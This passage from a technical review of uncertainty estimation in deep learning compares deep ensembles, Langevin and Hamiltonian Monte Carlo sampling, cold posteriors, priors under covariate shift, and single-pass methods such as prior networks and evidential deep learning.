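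Rahaman and Thiéry, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020), found that ensembling alone did not improve calibration when training sets were small. They recommended averaging the members' predictions, then fitting one temperature to the average. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that scaling the members before averaging works about as well, provided that the temperature is chosen for the ensemble as a whole.

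Scaling before averaging can, however, change the predicted label, which scaling after averaging never does. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and two others give it 0.30. The average is 0.52, so the ensemble predicts "cat". A temperature of 0.5 changes the three probabilities to about 0.997, 0.155 and 0.155, and the average falls to 0.44, so the ensemble predicts the other class.

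A single temperature may not be enough to calibrate an ensemble. *JUCAL* (2026) argues that scaling the members mainly adjusts aleatoric uncertainty, and adds a second constant to adjust epistemic uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between members.

None of these remedies removes the problem of shift. If Ovadia and colleagues' ensemble was underconfident on clean images, a temperature fitted on those images would be below 1, which would sharpen the predictions and worsen the overconfidence on badly corrupted images.

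### One larger network instead of several

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) directly challenged the need for ensembles. They compared an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks with one wider network that was about as good on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the ordinary test set and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected by the same procedure. The two approaches also tended to help on the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

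Abe and colleagues then tested whether disagreement between members gives an ensemble something that a single network lacks. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction by $U(p)=1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble of $M$ networks with average prediction $\bar p$,

$$U(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M U(p_m)+V,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. If two networks give "cat" 0.9 and 0.5 in a two-class problem, their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble gives "cat" 0.7 and has an uncertainty of 0.42. The remaining 0.08 is the disagreement.

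As expected, ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the members disagreed nearly as much on familiar images as on shifted ones. The extra disagreement under shift therefore came with extra uncertainty that the individual networks already showed.

In their last test, Abe and colleagues plotted image classifiers' error on ordinary test images against their error on shifted images. The points for such networks lie close to a line, and a method adds robustness of its own only if it does better than the line predicts. They drew the lines from 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and the ensembles fell on them. The slopes and intercepts for ensembles and for single networks differed by at most 1%. The results for NLL, the Brier score and a squared form of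 calibration error were similar. ECE was unsuitable for this test because a network's ECE on ordinary images barely predicted its ECE on shifted ones.

Mixing architectures can improve an ensemble, and the mixed ensembles of Zaidi and colleagues had beaten even a deep ensemble of the best of 15,625 architectures. But Abe and colleagues' mixed ensembles still performed under shift about as their ordinary scores would predict.

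These results are consistent with the 2019 scores, but they suggest that ensembles did better on corrupted images because they were better classifiers to begin with. Ovadia and colleagues found no benefit from doubling the filters of their network, but their wider network was no more accurate either. The comparison means little unless the larger network matches the ensemble's accuracy, and Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training such a network is not always easy.

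They also matched the two approaches by performance, not by computation. In 2020, Dan Kondratyuk and colleagues had reported that ensembles of smaller image classifiers could be more accurate than a single large one while using less computation, and that the advantage grew with model size. An engineer with a fixed computing budget may therefore still prefer the ensemble, but only because it reaches the same accuracy with less computation.

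### Ensembles that share weights

Several methods try to keep the benefits of an ensemble without storing and training complete copies of the network. BatchEnsemble gives all members one shared weight matrix per layer, which each member multiplies, entry by entry, by the outer product of its own two vectors. For a layer of 1000 by 1000 weights, four members need about 1.008 million numbers instead of 4 million. Other methods share the early layers and separate only the later ones, or use fixed dropout masks, one per member. MIMO trains one network to classify several images at once through separate inputs and outputs. At prediction time, every input receives the same image, so one pass gives several predictions. Sharing weights limits how far the members can differ. In Gillis and Trappenberg's classification, the strongest uncertainty estimates come only from methods whose members are distinct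 across the whole network. Abe and colleagues included BatchEnsemble, MIMO and MC dropout in their robustness test, and all three fell on the same line as ordinary networks.

### Natural shifts and pretrained networks

Seligmann and colleagues replaced artificial corruption with six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the shift comes from real use. A wildlife task tests networks on cameras in new locations, a satellite task on images from later years, and a cell-biology task on new experimental batches. Another task is to predict wealth in African regions from satellite images. The two text tasks are to detect toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of reviews by new customers. For every task except wealth prediction, the researchers fine-tuned networks already trained on other data.

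They reported a signed version of ECE, which averages accuracy minus confidence without taking absolute values. A model with 80% accuracy and 90% confidence scores −0.10, and a positive score means underconfidence. Ensembling nearly always lowered confidence. This improved calibration where the single model was overconfident, but could make an ensemble underconfident when its members were already well calibrated.

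On the three image classification tasks, ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single models. Ensembles of Bayesian models, such as SWAG or dropout networks, were only slightly better than ensembles of ordinary ones. On the wealth task, the differences in accuracy between methods were smaller than the noise.

Ensembling brought no benefit on either text task. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members end at the same solution because they all start from the same pretrained weights. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their image networks also shared pretrained weights, differing only in how their last layers were initialized, and ensembling helped there. They ruled out short training, since the toxic-comment networks were trained for 84,000 updates, close to the 97,000 for the wildlife image networks. Both text tasks used the same small language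 model, DistilBERT, so the result may be specific to that model. Last-layer Bayes by Backprop, the most accurate method on text, was more overconfident on the reviews than ordinary fine-tuning.

Ensembles also have less miscalibration to correct in pretrained networks. Matthias Minderer and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that the newest image classifiers, especially those without convolutional layers, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration suffered less under shift than that of older designs. Guo and colleagues had found in 2017 that more accurate networks were more overconfident, but this no longer held in general. Neither network size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the change, which suggests that architecture played a part.

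### Where ensembles stood in 2025 and 2026

Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard, and the evidence supports this for networks of moderate size trained from scratch. Averaging separately trained networks gives the best accuracy and log-likelihood for a given number of forward passes, and it needs almost no tuning. Ensembles lose this lead when compared with a single network of equal accuracy, and Seligmann and colleagues found no lead on fine-tuned text models. Ensembles have no reliable advantage in calibration on familiar data after each method is temperature-scaled. Gillis and Trappenberg also rate some methods that need only one forward pass among the best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

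A climate study provides stronger evidence for ensembles under shift. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* used 100 networks to predict the phase of El Niño up to 24 months ahead in simulations that run to 2100. Networks trained on the simulated years 1850 to 1949 got worse as the climate warmed. Disagreement between them rose with their errors, while the average entropy of their individual predictions became an unreliable guide to error. Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement added little beyond the members' own uncertainty may therefore not carry over from photographs to a problem as noisy as climate prediction.

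*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* also found that the ensemble's advantage over its average member grew with the shift. For the Brier score, this follows from the rise in disagreement, because the gain from averaging is exactly $V$. In the two-network example above, if the picture is a cat, the members' Brier scores (without the factor $1/K$) average 0.26 and the ensemble's is 0.18, a difference of 0.08. The comparison does not include a single larger network. The gains levelled off at 10 to 20 members, above the usual default of five.

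### Language models

Training several copies of a large language model is usually too expensive, and every copy would have to process every word of an answer. Other generative models have similar problems. *Flowing with Confidence* (de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues, 2026) considers models that build an image or a crystal structure in many small steps, all of which each ensemble member or dropout pass has to repeat for every output.

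Engineers can reduce the storage an ensemble needs by building it from LoRA adapters, the small trainable matrices described in the section on variational inference. For a weight matrix of 4096 by 4096, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the full matrix, so ten adapters add about 4% to the storage. Xi Wang, Laurence Aitchison and Maja Rudolph reported in 2023 that ensembles of such adapters improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates. Each member still needs its own forward pass, and because all members share the frozen weights, they are likely to share the mistakes those weights cause.

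The simplest approach needs only one model. Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so a user can ask the same question several times and treat agreement between the answers as confidence. But answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed *semantic entropy*, which measures the spread of the answers after grouping them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other. Suppose ten answers to a question about the capital of Australia all have different wording, but eight mean Canberra and two mean Sydney. The entropy over wordings is $\log 10\approx2.30$, the highest possible, while the entropy over meanings is 0.50.

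Sampling answers differs from averaging over weights because all the answers come from the same weights. Their spread describes one model's predictive distribution and does not show what another equally well-trained model would have answered. If the model has wrongly learned that Australia's capital is Sydney and gives that answer in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero.

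## Long-run sampling as a check on the approximations

None of the large comparisons included the exact posterior, so it was unclear from them whether poor results came from the approximations or from Bayesian averaging itself. Separating the two requires weights sampled from the true posterior. Sampling methods build a long chain of weight settings, each made by randomly changing the one before, so that the chain visits every region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. They don't need to compute the intractable integral in Bayes' rule, because it is the same for all weights and drops out of the gradient of $\log p(w\mid D)$.

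### Langevin dynamics

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, turned ordinary minibatch training into a sampler by adding noise to every step. With $N$ training examples and minibatches of $n$, the update is

$$\Delta w_t=\frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\left(\nabla\log p(w_t)+\frac Nn\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\log p(y_{ti}\mid x_{ti},w_t)\right)+\eta_t,\qquad \eta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\epsilon_t).$$

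The noise $\eta_t$ keeps the weights moving around the posterior. Without it, the update is gradient descent with weight decay, which settles at one good setting of the weights.

The minibatch adds its own noise, with variance $(\epsilon_t/2)^2V$, where $V$ is the variance of the gradient estimate. Halving the step size halves the variance of the deliberate noise but quarters the variance of the minibatch noise, so with small enough steps only the deliberate noise matters. Welling and Teh therefore reduced the step sizes towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014), in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, proved that averages over such a chain converge to the right values. The best schedule shrinks the steps in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$ after $m$ steps, which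 is slower than the original conditions allow. The error then falls at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times as many steps.

Practical runs are short and never reduce the step size to zero, which leaves a bias, as Vollmer (2015) points out in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. The one-weight model from the dropout section shows how large this bias can be. With a standard Gaussian prior, 1,000 measurements of variance 1, minibatches of 10 and a fixed step size of 0.0001, the variance of the samples settles at 3.6 times the exact value. Using all the data at every step would make it only 2.6% too high. This fits the remark in *Quantifying the mini-batching error in Bayesian inference for Adaptive Langevin dynamics* (2021) that the bias from minibatches outweighs the bias from finite steps. With minibatches of 10, steps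 a hundred times smaller cut the excess to 2.5%, but the chain then needs a hundred times as many of them to travel as far.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) removes the bias by using the whole dataset at every step and checking each move. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. With $f(w)=\log p(D\mid w)+\log p(w)$, one iteration goes as follows:

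1. Give the particle a random momentum $m$ from $\mathcal N(0,I)$.
2. Simulate its path in many small steps of size $\Delta$. Each step adds $\frac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w)$ to $m$, then $\Delta m$ to $w$, then $\frac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w)$ to $m$ again.
3. Accept the end point $(w',m')$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\exp\left(f(w')-\tfrac12\|m'\|^2-f(w)+\tfrac12\|m\|^2\right)\right\}.$$
Otherwise keep the old $w$ and count it again.

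A frictionless particle conserves its total energy, so a perfect simulation would pass the acceptance test every time. Finite steps cause small errors in the energy, and a move that raises it by 0.3 has a 74% chance of acceptance. The test corrects exactly for these errors. The momentum carries the particle much farther than the random walk of Langevin dynamics would, but each small step needs a gradient over the entire training set.

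### Cold posteriors

Before anyone had run HMC on a modern image classifier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used an improved Langevin sampler with momentum to test whether the posterior was worth approximating. They sampled from

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\bigl(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T},$$

where the *temperature* $T$ is unrelated to the one in temperature scaling. $T=1$ gives the Bayesian posterior. A lower $T$ gives a sharper *cold posterior*, as if each training example had appeared $1/T$ times. For a Gaussian posterior, $T=0.1$ divides the variance by ten.

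Wenzel and colleagues found that a 20-layer residual network averaged over the posterior at $T=1$ predicted worse on CIFAR-10 than a single network trained with SGD. At temperatures below 0.1, its accuracy and NLL improved greatly, and its Brier score and ECE also improved. Even $T=10^{-4}$ beat both $T=1$ and the single network. For a text classifier on film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They also listed eight earlier papers that had sharpened the posterior or shrunk the complexity term, two of them by accident.

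If the prior and likelihood described the data correctly, $T=1$ would give the best predictions on average. The fault therefore had to lie in the sampler, the likelihood or the prior. Wenzel and colleagues largely ruled out the sampler as the cause. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the model itself, its results matched those of HMC, and it worked best at $T=1$. On CIFAR-10, cold posteriors gave better predictions than $T=1$ at every minibatch size from 32 to 256.

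The likelihood was harder to rule out as the cause. Data augmentation, which trains on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image, has no exact counterpart in Bayes' rule, and neither does batch normalization, which makes the prediction for one image depend on others. An experiment without these practices still showed the effect, but Wenzel and colleagues called it "slightly inconclusive". They thought the prior was a more likely cause. Each network drawn at random from the standard Gaussian prior put nearly all the training images in only a few classes. Changing the prior's variance did not fix the problem, which got worse in larger networks.

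Wilson and Izmailov had defended cold posteriors as ordinary posteriors for a model with a different likelihood, an argument that Wenzel and colleagues rejected. Laurence Aitchison offered another explanation in 2020, based on how people build benchmark datasets. If an image enters the dataset only when three people independently give it the same label, the probability of that agreement is the cube of the network's probability for the label. The usual likelihood includes this probability only once, so it understates the evidence, and cubing the likelihood would be correct.

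### The argument over priors

In a 2020 blog post, Gelada and Buckman made a more general case against the priors in use. Neural networks are flexible enough to fit wrong labels, so two networks can both label every training image correctly even if one is also right about new images and the other has learned deliberately wrong labels for some of them. Both give the training data a likelihood of 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the prior gives them equal probability, so does the posterior, however much training data there is. Gelada and Buckman called such a prior "generalization-agnostic".

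Gelada and Buckman suspected that a Gaussian prior over weights gives similar probabilities to networks trained on right labels and networks trained on wrong ones. Training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values in either case, and a Gaussian gives similar probabilities to nearby weights. If so, Bayesian networks might work in practice only because the approximations were far from the true posterior. Gelada and Buckman admitted that this part was speculation, but they argued that anyone who claims good uncertainty estimates from a Bayesian network must show that the prior is good.

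Andrew Gordon Wilson had already replied at length to an earlier version of the argument on Twitter. In his work with Izmailov, he argues that the important prior is the one over functions, which depends on the architecture as well as the prior over weights. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filters across the whole image, so it favours functions that recognize a cat wherever it appears. On this view, a vague prior over weights can still produce an informative prior over functions. Accurate samples from the posterior could test the two positions, because if the prior does not favour functions that generalize, the network should classify new images no better than chance.

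### The posterior on 512 processors

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, drew such samples with full-batch HMC on 512 Google TPU processors. Their main network was the 20-layer residual network, with batch normalization replaced by a method that normalizes each image separately. They trained it on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without data augmentation.

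The team chose a path length of $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior, because it would give independent samples if the posterior were a spherical Gaussian. With a prior variance of 1/5, the path length is 0.702, so a step size of $10^{-5}$ requires 70,248 gradient calculations per sample. Each sample took about an hour. The team ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 from each. This took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, compared with 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 networks.

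To check convergence, the team computed $\hat R$, which compares the variance of all the chains pooled together with the average variance inside each chain. It is near 1 when the chains cover the same region. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images and 98% of those on film reviews. $\hat R$ was very large for some individual weights, so the chains had not covered the same regions of weight space. This matters less for prediction, since different weights can compute the same function. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one.

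The table compares the HMC samples with methods that need less computation, using networks trained on clean images. Agreement is the percentage of images that a method labels the same way as HMC. Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the average of the other two.

| Method | Clean: accuracy (%) | Clean: agreement (%) | Clean: distance | Corrupted: accuracy (%) | Corrupted: agreement (%) | Corrupted: distance |
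|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 | 86.0 | 0.133 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 0.334 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 0.220 |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 0.245 |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 0.214 |
| Langevin with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 0.194 |

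On clean images, the ensemble was about as close to HMC as plain Langevin dynamics was, and clearly closer than mean-field inference. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's reading of ensembles as approximate Bayesian averaging, though the cyclical Langevin sampler was closer still. According to the paper's text, ensembles were closer to HMC than Langevin dynamics on clean images, but its table shows them slightly farther away, at a distance of 0.115 against 0.110.

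HMC was 1.2 points more accurate than the ensemble on clean images and had higher accuracy and log-likelihood on film reviews. Its ECE was similar to that of the other averaging methods. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble and 0.991 for a detector designed for such tasks.

These gains are over rival networks handicapped by training without data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues trained a single SGD network of similar design on all 50,000 images with random flips and crops, and it reached 92.2% accuracy, more than HMC. Engineers can add augmentation directly to an ensemble, but nobody had a clean way to add it to HMC.

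Data augmentation also turned out to explain much of the cold-posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' own sampling code with and without it:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | $T=1$ | $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, augmentation | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Batch normalization, no augmentation | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Per-image normalization, augmentation | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Per-image normalization, no augmentation | 84.3 | 80.8 |

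Cooling the posterior helped only with data augmentation. One plausible reason is that training on many versions of each image gives the network more evidence than the likelihood accounts for, since the likelihood counts each image once. The finding removes an objection to Bayes' rule, but $T=1$ is still not the better practical choice, because a cold posterior with augmentation has the highest accuracy in the table.

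Augmentation cannot explain the result on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use it on that task. HMC had its best accuracy and log-likelihood there at $T=1$. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at $T=1$, compared with 81% in the 2020 paper. The sampler's settings therefore probably account for part of the difference.

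The HMC results count against the strongest form of Gelada and Buckman's argument. With a plain Gaussian prior, an accurate sampler labelled about 90% of new images correctly, which would not have been possible if the prior gave no preference to networks that generalize. On film reviews, three families of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. HMC also beat ordinary training on both datasets over wide ranges of prior variance.

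### Why exact averaging failed on damaged images

HMC did worst on corrupted images, though the reviewer who blamed the approximations in 2019 had expected otherwise. Averaged over all corruptions, its accuracy was 6 percentage points below the ensemble's and no better than a single ordinary network's. On photographs with the strongest blocky corruption, HMC got 44% right and the ordinary network 69%.

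Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data never constrain. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black, with value zero, in every training image, so a weight that multiplies one of them cannot affect the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, and every posterior sample contains a random value for it.

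The random weights on the corner pixels do no harm while those pixels are black. Suppose noise sets 100 of them to 0.5, and each weight into a hidden unit has a prior variance of 0.2. The unit's input then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\times0.5^2\times0.2}\approx2.2$. Averaging over many samples would cancel these changes in a linear model, but not in a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs and block negative ones. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the unconstrained weights to zero, so the network ignores the corners.

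The argument extends to any fixed linear relation among the inputs. If two pixels always have equal values in the training data, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference keeps its prior spread, as in the two-weight model from the section on variational inference. When noise makes the pixels unequal in a test image, that spread enters the prediction. The same happens in convolutional networks with fixed linear relations among the pixels of small patches.

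Experiments supported the explanation. In fully connected networks on MNIST, the sampled weights had almost exactly the prior's spread along directions in which the training images hardly vary. Noise added along those directions reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian network but not of the ordinary one. Bayesian networks also performed best under rotation, scaling and shifting, which mostly preserve the relations among pixels. Under fog and brightness changes, a convolutional network with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

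Ensembles avoid this problem because each member is an ordinary network in which weight decay has shrunk the weights that the training data do not constrain. An ensemble therefore lacks the posterior's spread over those weights, which makes it a less accurate approximation of the posterior but more robust to corrupted images. So closer approximations could do worse under shift, and the table gives some support for this. Of the two Langevin samplers, the cyclical one was closer to HMC and less accurate on corrupted images.

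The proposed remedy was a prior for the first layer with covariance $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ a scale and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Under this prior, weights vary little in directions where the training inputs don't vary. It improved accuracy on most corruptions and made Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles in the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though they still did worse than ordinary training when image contrast changed. Cold posteriors were less reliable, since they helped against noise but hurt on some other corruptions of MNIST.

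This remedy answers part of Gelada and Buckman's demand for a justified prior. A Gaussian prior that generalized well to ordinary test images made a harmful assumption about directions the training data did not cover, and researchers found it only by testing under distribution shift.

### Doubts about the chains

HMC gives exact samples only if it runs long enough. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the samples that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had released. All three chains gave the same label to 90% of clean test images, but to fewer than 60% under some corruptions. To test whether the limited number of samples could explain the disagreement, they resampled the first chain to build artificial chains, which agreed on more than 94% of images throughout. At the highest corruption strength, the real chains' accuracies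 differed by up to 8 percentage points on some corruptions, and one chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption they examined.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that the chains had not explored the full posterior, even with this much computing power. The original checks had mainly covered clean images, where disagreement is hardest to detect, so the exact size of HMC's deficit on corrupted images is uncertain. The explanation for the deficit is more certain, because the result about unconstrained weights is a theorem about the exact posterior, so it holds whether or not a chain has converged.

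The same paper tests whether sampling every weight is worthwhile. On a curve with a gap in the data, HMC over only the first hidden layer represented uncertainty in the gap about as well as HMC over all the weights, and ran about seven times faster. On regression datasets with a gap, sampling more of the weights improved predictions up to a point, then made them worse. In a larger residual network on CIFAR-10, mean-field inference over all the weights had an NLL of 0.214, compared with 0.187 for ordinary training and 0.168 when only the last block and the output layer were random.

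The paper's appendix reports that Sharma and colleagues used held-out examples to choose how many times to count the data in their HMC runs on three small regression datasets. The best factor was 1 on Boston housing, 6 on yacht and 8 on energy. A factor above 1 sharpens the posterior, making it "cold". None of these experiments used images or data augmentation, so augmentation cannot be the only reason cold posteriors predict better.

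### Samplers since 2025

Because full-batch HMC is impractical for most users, recent work has returned to minibatch samplers and their bias. Paulin (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, proves new bounds on the bias that remains at a fixed step size. A standard argument bounds the part of this bias caused by minibatching only in proportion to the square root of the step size, so a step size a hundred times smaller reduces the bound only tenfold.

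*Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) aims to limit the damage that a single unusual minibatch can do. Its sampler moves every weight by the same distance at each step, $\sqrt{2\delta}$ for a step size $\delta$, and the gradient affects only the probability of moving up or down. With $\delta=0.0002$ the distance is 0.02. If the gradient of the negative log-posterior is 30, the weight moves down with probability 0.65. An extreme gradient of 1,000 would shift the weight by 0.2 in the Langevin sampler used for comparison, but by only 0.02 in the new one.

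The new sampler stayed stable with small minibatches and extreme gradient noise, where Langevin dynamics failed. It predicted as well or better in tests that included classifying sentiment with a language model. Very large gradients would push the probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1, so the program clips them to that range, which can reintroduce a bias. Mensch and colleagues found no serious effect from the clipping at the step sizes they tested.

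## Uncertainty from a single forward pass

An ensemble or a sampler has to run the network once for every weight setting in its average. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, timed residual networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. One network took 3.9 milliseconds per image and an ensemble of ten took 38.1. The ensemble also needs ten times the memory, and a car or a voice assistant often has to respond in real time. From 2018 on, researchers therefore proposed networks that estimate their uncertainty in one pass. Some output a probability distribution over the class probabilities, while others measure how far an input lies from the training data.

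### Two ways to be 50% sure

An ordinary classifier outputs one list of class probabilities, $\pi$. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, trained a *prior network*, which outputs $K$ positive numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$. These define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over such lists:

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi\mid\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_{c=1}^K\pi_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_{c=1}^K\alpha_c.$$

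The network's prediction is the mean, $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$ for class $c$. The sum $\alpha_0$, the *precision*, controls how closely the distribution gathers around that mean. Two Dirichlet distributions for a two-class problem can give the same prediction with very different precisions:

| Dirichlet | Prediction | Standard deviation of the probability | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
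|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50:50 | 0.29 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| (50, 50) | 50:50 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

Under (1, 1), every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which suits an input unlike anything in the training data. Under (50, 50), the probability is almost certainly between 0.4 and 0.6, which suits the smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the probability lists drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, and the epistemic part is the total minus that average. Researchers often split an ensemble's entropy in the same way, using the members' predictions as the lists.

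If the network sets $\alpha_c=e^{z_c}$, where $z_c$ is the logit, the Dirichlet mean is the ordinary softmax. Adding 3.9 to both logits changes $\alpha$ from (1, 1) to about (50, 50) without changing the prediction. As Malinin and Gales point out, ordinary classification training therefore leaves the precision undetermined, and the network has to learn it some other way.

### Training on chosen outliers

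Malinin and Gales supplied the missing information with a second training set of unfamiliar images. Their loss is

$$\mathbb E_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\bigr]+\mathbb E_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\bigr].$$

For familiar images, the target $\hat\alpha$ is a sharp distribution around the correct class, with a precision that the researchers set by hand to 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for MNIST. For outliers, the target is flat. The outliers were CIFAR-100 images for CIFAR-10 and samples from a simple generative model for MNIST.

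The network trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.906 for MC dropout and 0.908 for an ordinary network. Its error rate was slightly higher, at 8.5% against 8.0%. In another experiment, heavy noise on the MNIST digits made the classes hard to tell apart. An ordinary network's entropy was high for both the digits and unfamiliar characters, so it separated them with an AUROC of only 0.584. A measure of the Dirichlet distribution's spread reached 0.998. The 2018 paper did not test deep ensembles.

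The 2018 loss handles ambiguous inputs badly. Suppose an input has label A half the time and label B the other half, with Dirichlet targets (101, 1) and (1, 101). A single Dirichlet has to cover both peaks, and the best fit is about (0.21, 0.21), which is even more spread out than the flat target for outliers. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, swapped the two distributions in the KL divergence. The best fit is then the average of the targets, (51, 51), as it should be. On CIFAR-10 the change cut the error rate from 14.7% to 7.5%.

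They also compared the new version with an ensemble of five networks:

| Training images | Training outliers | Unfamiliar test images | AUROC, ensemble | AUROC, prior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.895 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.932 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.903 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.789 | 0.848 |
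| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | 0.578 |

The prior network performed best in five of the six tests, but unlike the ensemble, it was trained with outliers. In the last row it did little better than chance. Malinin and Gales attributed that failure to the classifier and the choice of outliers, not to the loss. Engineers cannot know in advance which unfamiliar inputs a system will meet, so the need to choose outliers is a serious practical weakness.

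### Evidence without outliers

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) trains a similar network without outliers. The network replaces the softmax with outputs $e_k\ge0$, called *evidence*, and sets $\alpha_k=e_k+1$. With $S=\sum_k\alpha_k$, its uncertainty estimate is $u=K/S$. If a ten-class network gives 40 units of evidence to one class and none to the others, $S$ is 50, that class has probability 0.82 and $u$ is 0.2. For the two distributions in the earlier example, $u$ is 1 for (1, 1) and 0.02 for (50, 50).

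With $p_k=\alpha_k/S$ and $y_k$ equal to 1 for the true label and 0 otherwise, the loss for one example is

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\left[(y_k-p_k)^2+\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr],$$

where $\tilde\alpha$ is $\alpha$ with the evidence for the true class removed. The KL term penalizes evidence for wrong classes, and its weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data.

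Sensoy and colleagues trained an evidential network on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. Its accuracy on the familiar classes was 83%, against 79% for a deep ensemble and 84% for dropout. Its predictions on the unfamiliar classes had higher entropy than those of every rival. However, the researchers plotted entropy only for the unfamiliar images, so the results do not show how well entropy separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

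### What labels cannot teach

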